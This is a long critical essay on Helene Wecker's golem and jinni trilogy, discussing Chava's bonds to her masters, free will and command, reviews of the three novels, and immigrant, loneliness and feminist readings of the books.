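Yossele is loyal only to Kreindel, while Chava has to choose among the wishes of everyone nearby. That makes him more predictable than Chava, but more dangerous to anyone who frightens Kreindel. If his bond works as Chava's did with Rotfeld, Kreindel wouldn't have to order him to attack, since her pain or panic might be enough. Rotfeld calmed Chava by telling her that the doctor had come to help. A scared child may not think to calm Yossele in time, and an orphanage must have plenty to scare or anger her.

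Kreindel is brave, clever and well-meaning, so she doesn't have Schaalman's faults as a master, but she is a lonely child. Under Schaalman's rule, someone must be prepared to destroy Yossele. Kreindel is best placed to do it, but he is her only friend.

Kirkus Reviews' *The Hidden Palace* says that Kreindel "knows a golem when she sees one", and she recognises that her cookery teacher, Chava, is one. Chava in turn comes across the golem Yossele. She is now in roughly the same position as Meyer when he followed her through the streets, an adult who knows that there is a golem among people who suspect nothing. She also knows from the dance hall what a bound golem will do to someone it would otherwise never hurt.

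Wecker pairs Yossele with Dima, a jinniyeh (female jinni) who can touch iron and whose tribe has banished her. Dima has no cuff and no master, and Byrnes compares her to the selfish Ahmad of the first book. In Book Notions' *Q&A With Helene Wecker* (2026), Wecker said that meeting Yossele and Dima tests Chava's and Ahmad's loyalty to each other. The novel does not end with the four settling down together. After a fire in which people believe Ahmad has died, he has to go into hiding, and he and Chava spend years apart.

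### An empty house in Brooklyn

By 1930, when *The Gates of Midnight* opens, Chava is the caretaker of an empty house in Brooklyn. Ahmad works as an architect in Chicago, and they talk by telephone every night. Wecker's website describes Chava as "half-withdrawn" from the world. She feels the wishes of everyone nearby, so an empty house must be restful, and living there reduces the chance that she will hurt anyone. It is a lonely arrangement for a creature made to look after people, although Blumberg-Kason (2026) writes in her review of the novel that Chava still has a circle of friends.

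Seclusion does not protect Chava from Schaalman. In 1900 Ahmad buried the copper flask that held him in the Syrian desert and asked the local jinn to guard it. (Blumberg-Kason puts the burial at the end of *The Hidden Palace*, but Ahmad takes the flask to Syria in the epilogue of the first novel and returns to New York as the second begins.) Sealing Schaalman in the flask ended his control over Chava without killing him, so for thirty years her safety has depended on nobody finding it. In the third novel, people dig it up without knowing what it is. Schaalman blames Chava for his imprisonment and sets out for New York.

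Wecker was already thinking about this kind of problem while writing the book. In a panel discussion on golems that McGovern (2022) published as *Off-Topic (45)*, she called a golem a weapon and asked whether its owners would keep it in the attic for the rest of existence. She said that it would wake up at some point, and that the third novel shared the theme because a creature that might live for ever and is out in the world is "a bomb waiting to go off".

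### Commands and commandments

Wecker described the locket in late 2022 at the New York Jewish Book Festival, where she and Judith Shulevitz, who writes for *The Atlantic*, discussed whether golems, robots and artificial intelligence could ever be religious. Amy Schwartz, an editor at *Moment* magazine, moderated, and the magazine published a condensed transcript in July 2023.

Schwartz asked what humans have that golems and robots lack. Wecker first compared golems with robots, and suggested that people can buy and sell a robot but not a golem. She then remembered that Rotfeld had paid for his golem and decided, on the spot by her own account, that the difference lies in the golem's connection to its master and its community. This fits Yossele well but fits Chava poorly, since she has no master for nearly all of three novels and Wecker still calls her a golem. Meyer's formula is also awkward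 for the idea, because it allows one person to hand a golem over to another, much as if she were property.

Her distinction between a command and a commandment is more useful. People decide whether to keep commandments, she said, and "could always stop without our brains exploding". Most of what Meyer tells Chava is like a commandment. He advises her to judge people by their actions and to keep her secret, and she can ignore him, as she does within hours of his death, whereas she could not ignore Schaalman. Meyer's teaching is therefore less reliable than a command, but it leaves her able to refuse when somebody wants her to do something terrible.

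Shulevitz argued that golem stories end in rebellion because the makers have done something unforgivable. They have created a being in their own image, as if they were God, and then denied it free will. Schwartz added that a master fears someone he knows he has wronged. Wecker agreed, and mentioned that several Black writers on the golem panel had strongly identified with the slavery in the legend. She said that whoever makes a golem has to be "the tyrant" and control it, which is untenable for anyone with a moral sense. Meyer, unlike Schaalman, struggles with this position. He can't bring himself to destroy Chava but is afraid to leave her free, and he spends his last months looking for a kind way to take away her will.

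The panel also discussed real machines. Shulevitz reported that ChatGPT had written her an essay that a political scientist rated as good work for a fourteen-year-old, and she cited chatbots' own statements that they had no feelings or free will. Those remarks are dated because they describe the systems of 2022, which later ones have far surpassed. Wecker's question has aged better. She asked at what point being trained very well becomes the same as free will, and nobody on the panel had an answer.

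When Schwartz brought up Chava's free will, Wecker said that a main character has to have it. She immediately qualified this, saying that other writers could probably manage without it but she couldn't, because the choices and the stakes would fall apart. She had told an earlier interviewer, whom Byrnes quotes, that Chava was closer to the Golem of Prague in the first drafts and that this "wouldn't do for a main character". So Chava is free because Wecker needed a heroine. Within the story, she is free because her master dies of a burst appendix, not because anyone decides to free her.

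A novelist may start there, but the first book then assumes Chava's freedom more than it argues for it. The comparison with the alternative is also lopsided, because the only person who ever rebinds her is a murderer and the kindly master Meyer hoped for never appears. A reader who thinks Chava would be safer with a decent owner can object that Wecker never tests that idea.

Even so, some events in the books count against that reader's view. The worst thing Chava does as a free golem happens in the alley, where she misjudges how much force her friend needs, and afterwards she feels guilty and becomes more careful. Under Schaalman she attacks her closest friend and nearly kills Saleh, who had helped her save that friend's life. Once she had agreed to serve Schaalman, no amount of care on her part could have prevented this. Kreindel is a decent master, and her golem is dangerous anyway. Wecker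 may have given Chava free will for the sake of the plot, but neither of the masters she wrote, one wicked and one kind, makes a golem safe.

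## How critics and scholars have read the books

Reviewers mostly liked *The Golem and the Jinni* when it came out in April 2013. *BookPage*'s "A supernatural love story" (2013) ranked it above every fantasy debut since Susanna Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell*, published about a decade earlier. In *The Forward*, Curt Schleier found it hard to believe this was a first novel and jokingly wondered whether an otherworldly power had helped write it. *Entertainment Weekly* gave it an A.

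The novel won prizes in 2014. Gillenwater lists the Mythopoeic Award, for fantasy in the spirit of J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis; the Cabell First Novelist Award, from Virginia Commonwealth University; and the Harold U. Ribalow Prize, Hadassah Magazine's annual literary award. The novel was also a finalist for the Nebula and World Fantasy Awards, two of the best-known prizes in the genre.

Even admirers of the novel thought it too long. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review but found that it "runs on too long for what is in essence a fairy tale". Chris Bohjalian complained in *The Washington Post* that the jinni's ancient history, the period detail and the sorcerer's quest for eternal life overwhelmed the story. Publishers Weekly thought the ending "dips into melodrama", though its reviewer forgave this for the sake of the human characters. The reviewer for Fantasy Literature badly wanted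 to love the book but only liked it. Ann Walker, a reader who reviewed it on the website Worlds Without End in 2015, would gladly have read a whole novel about the golem and the jinni exploring New York. She estimated that the first 80 per cent of the book was like that, before the plot intruded.

The fantasy writer Kotar (2016) objected to the ending for a different reason. He argues that Wecker makes free will an illusion but then writes the epilogue as though both characters had it, which he calls unforgivable. In Chava's case, though, the plot explains the change, because Schaalman's hold over her has ended by then. A reader may still doubt how free she is while strangers' wishes pull at her, but that doubt applies to the whole novel, not just the epilogue.

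### The later volumes

The sequel, *The Hidden Palace*, earned Wecker a second starred review from Kirkus Reviews, whose reviewer enjoyed every page but said the story demands a lot of suspended disbelief. The book blog Collected Miscellany quotes several other opinions. Publishers Weekly compared the sequel to a Dickens serial, whereas it saw the first book as a battle between good and evil. Paul Di Filippo of *Locus* magazine thought the sequel was a complete success, and Liz Bourke of Tor.com admired its attention to domestic life.

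The blogger had been a big fan of the first novel but found this one slow to start and lacking in drive. Two readers quoted from Goodreads were also disappointed. One called the book overlong and meandering, with no action until the very end, and the other thought the pace uneven and the ending rushed. They seem to have been bored by the same quality Bourke likes, the time spent on the characters' daily lives. Walker had wanted more of this from the first novel.

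*The Gates of Midnight* has had less time to collect reviews. Kirkus Reviews called it a "well-spun, fan-pleasing story" that ends happily, according to LitStack's *Spotlight on “The Gates of Midnight” by Helene Wecker*. Some of the other praise LitStack prints for this third novel is about the second, *The Hidden Palace*. One quotation comes from the 2021 Kirkus review of that book, and another, from BookPage, mentions the sinking of the *Titanic* and the eight years readers had waited for a sequel.

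Blumberg-Kason reviewed the new book for the Jewish Book Council the day before publication. She praised its sense of place and singled out a Chicago scene in which Ahmad takes his first aeroplane flight. The Times of Israel's *Golem and Jinni bid bittersweet goodbye in final book* (2026) sounds sadder about the ending than the Kirkus review, but the goodbye may partly be Wecker's own to her characters. She told Book Notions that she got a little emotional writing it, after more than twenty years with them.

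In the same September 2026 interview, Wecker said that producers had optioned the first book several times but that nobody had yet made a film. A historical setting with fantasy effects would be expensive. Her ideal cast would have Rachel Weisz, as she was in 2000, playing Chava, and Ben Kingsley as Schaalman.

### A story about immigrants

Wecker hopes readers will come away with a sense of how hard immigrant life is. She told Book Notions that she meant both the inner conflicts and the practical problems of earning a living and learning a language, and that fantastic characters let her exaggerate them. Chava has to find a job and a room like any newcomer, but she also has to learn to eat, because people would notice if she never did. The first reviewers saw this theme. Susann Cokal wrote in *The New York Times* that the novel lends itself to allegory, and Carmela Ciuraru, in *USA Today*,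 called it a traditional story of assimilation in which the golem and the jinni have to suppress their true natures.

Much of the plot fits an immigrant story, from Chava's arrival without a ticket to her job in a bakery. But as Gillenwater points out, she and Ahmad instinctively understand every human language, so they escape one of the two practical problems that Wecker names. Chava also has no old country to miss, because she is only days old when she reaches New York and has left behind only a crate in the hold. Ahmad has a home to long for, a glass palace in the desert, but he left it as a prisoner and came to New York in a flask, so he is more of an exile than an immigrant.

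A more serious problem for the immigration reading is that Chava is dangerous. People who fear immigrants often imagine that their neighbours are hiding something and will turn violent, and a story sympathetic to immigrants would normally show that this fear is mistaken. Chava is hiding something, and she nearly kills a man in an alley. Ciuraru makes the suppression of the characters' natures sound like a pure loss, but some of it keeps Chava's neighbours safer. Immigration explains her false papers and her loneliness much better than it explains why she has to control herself.

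In *Fantasy: How It Works* (2022), the fantasy scholar Brian Attebery calls the novel a "metaphorical autobiography". The phrase suits the book's origin in stories about Wecker's own family and her husband's, but it suits the quarrels between Chava and Ahmad less well. Nussbaum observes that Chava does not consider herself Jewish and that Ahmad finds religion ludicrous. They argue about duty and secrecy, and hardly as a Jew and an Arab would. For the same reason, little in the text supports BookPage's half-joking suggestion that Middle East peace negotiators should consider the novel.

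### Loneliness and the ordinary widow

Nussbaum wrote in August 2013 that the novel's real subject is loneliness. She argues that stories of immigrants in America usually show their world opening up, but Chava and Ahmad find New York at least as restrictive as the places they came from. The human characters are hardly better off. Meyer and his nephew never make up after their quarrel over religion, Anna raises her child alone, and Arbeely wonders whether he has been a bachelor too long. When Meyer dies, Chava cannot go to his funeral because she is a woman. She and Ahmad have only each other, and Nussbaum says that even then each has found "someone to be alone with".

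Nussbaum also asks what the novel gains from magic. She doubts that it would be very different if the cover stories were true, and Chava really were a naive young widow and Ahmad a headstrong Bedouin, except that it would have no reason to exist. She thinks the fantasy lends relevance to a story whose characters' feelings are all on the surface. She compares it with Millen Brand's *The Outward Room* (1937), a realistic novel about a woman who runs away from a mental institution to New York and falls in love with a factory worker. She finds Brand's description of the tenements stark and Wecker's nostalgic.

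A human character could replace Ahmad fairly easily. A vain young man with no magic could seduce an heiress, resent a share in a business and announce that his life is his own. Chava is much harder to replace. A human widow might have obeyed Rotfeld for years and hated it in private, which Schaalman promised a golem would never do. She might have wept while the surgeon operated, but she probably wouldn't have had to stop herself from throttling him. Nor would a rabbi have spent months deciding whether to destroy her or take away her will, as one does with Chava.

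Chava's drive to obey also changes the loneliness that Nussbaum values. Unlike a lonely widow who has no idea what the people around her feel, Chava knows what everyone in a crowded room wants and feels that she ought to provide it, while none of them knows what she is. Company, the usual cure for loneliness, only makes hers worse. If a realistic novel described a woman who felt like that, readers would take it as a figure of speech or an illness, and they would not have to ask what someone owes to people whose wishes she really can sense.

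Nussbaum's charge of obviousness is harder to answer. Wecker has a good reason to state wishes outright when her heroine can sense them, but Nussbaum's example is a speech by Ahmad, who can't. Not every reader minds the obviousness. Blumberg-Kason finds the characters so easy to relate to that the story often seems to her more like historical fiction than fantasy. Nussbaum had noticed much the same thing and counted it against the book, but Blumberg-Kason recommends the novel for that reason to people who don't usually read fantasy.

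She also thinks that the wizard plot spoils the ending. She finds Schaalman interesting as a dissipated old man who knows he is damned, but much less so as a villain the others have to stop. The last chapters do replace a slow, melancholy friendship with a conventional showdown. But without a villain, nobody would bind Chava again, and readers would learn what a master can do to her only from her few hours with Rotfeld and from Schaalman's sales talk. The binding scene needs a ruthless man with Meyer's formula, but it does not need Schaalman's past lives or his thousand-year-old connection with Ahmad. Leaving those out would have spared readers like Bohjalian many pages.

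### A woman made to serve

Nussbaum remarks in passing that Chava's sensitivity to other people's wishes matches the common idea of women as caretakers and helpmeets. Herzig builds a feminist reading on that resemblance. Her article, in Johns Hopkins University's *Macksey Journal*, is early work that refers readers to her bachelor's thesis on female golems. She starts from Moshe Idel's remark that classical Jewish texts call an unmarried woman a golem, meaning unfinished. In Herzig's reading, a wife made of clay shows in extreme form what men expected of wives in general.

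Herzig credits Wecker with turning the old tale of the female servant against the men who want one. Rotfeld orders a golem because no woman will have him, and Schaalman is a disgraced rabbi rather than the holy man of earlier legends. Herzig slips, though, in saying that Schaalman made Chava "for the pleasures of a bed". In the opening excerpted on BookBrowse, Schaalman says that golems are not built for that. But Rotfeld blushes when he hears this, so Herzig may well be right about what Rotfeld wanted.

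Herzig also criticizes Meyer, whose treatment of Chava she calls well-meaning paternalism. She considers it in some ways more dangerous than Schaalman's open contempt because it is harder to see. No man directs Chava during the short time between Rotfeld's death and Meyer's arrival, and it is then that she looks at the Statue of Liberty and feels kinship with another "constructed woman". Meyer then teaches her to stay indoors at night. After Meyer's death, Ahmad tells her that nothing prevents her from going out, and she replies by repeating Meyer's warning.

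Meyer had better reasons than propriety for keeping Chava at home, since an angry crowd had surrounded her on her first day in the city. But Ahmad has an equally dangerous secret and still walks wherever he likes over Arbeely's protests, which shows that the rule keeping Chava at home is a rule for women. Herzig never mentions the formula for removing Chava's will, which could have strengthened her case. Meyer worked it out for Chava's own good, without asking her.

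In the second half of the article, Herzig turns to Wecker's own limits and finds it strange that a feminist novelist should give her heroine a natural urge to serve and a liking for housework. She regrets that Chava has no taste for reading, which Meyer attributes to her nature, and compares Chava to Echo, the nymph of Greek myth who can only repeat what others say. The comparison fails early in the novel, when Chava contradicts Rotfeld about his pain within minutes of waking. The complaint about learning was fair in 2021, but Chava's teacher training and Kreindel's stolen lessons in *The Hidden Palace* partly answer it.

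Herzig also asks why Chava never uses her gift to manipulate people for her own ends. Wecker has said that she wanted to keep the golem innocent. That explains the choice, but Chava still resembles a very old idea of the good woman, because she can sense what almost everyone around her wants and hardly benefits from it.

Herzig's last reservation is that Chava deserved respect as a golem all along, but Wecker makes her earn it by passing for a normal woman, and by the end has "domesticated" her. Herzig writes as a posthumanist, someone who denies that being human should decide who deserves respect, partly because the people who defined "human" so often had only white Christian men in mind.

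Wecker does not present passing as a success, however. Gillenwater quotes lines in which Chava lies beside her husband at night reminding herself to breathe, afraid he will notice that her hair never grows, and begins to "wonder whether she still had a will of her own". Ahmad tells her at their first meeting that she isn't human, but he comes to like her anyway. Herzig herself cites that line as a way of recognising a person without calling her human. By the end of the first novel, Chava's marriage is over and Ahmad is her closest companion.

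She still has to pretend with almost everyone else. In *The Gates of Midnight*, according to LitStack's summary, she hopes to make her house in Brooklyn a refuge for other magical beings. This is closer to what Herzig wanted, although they would still be hiding there.
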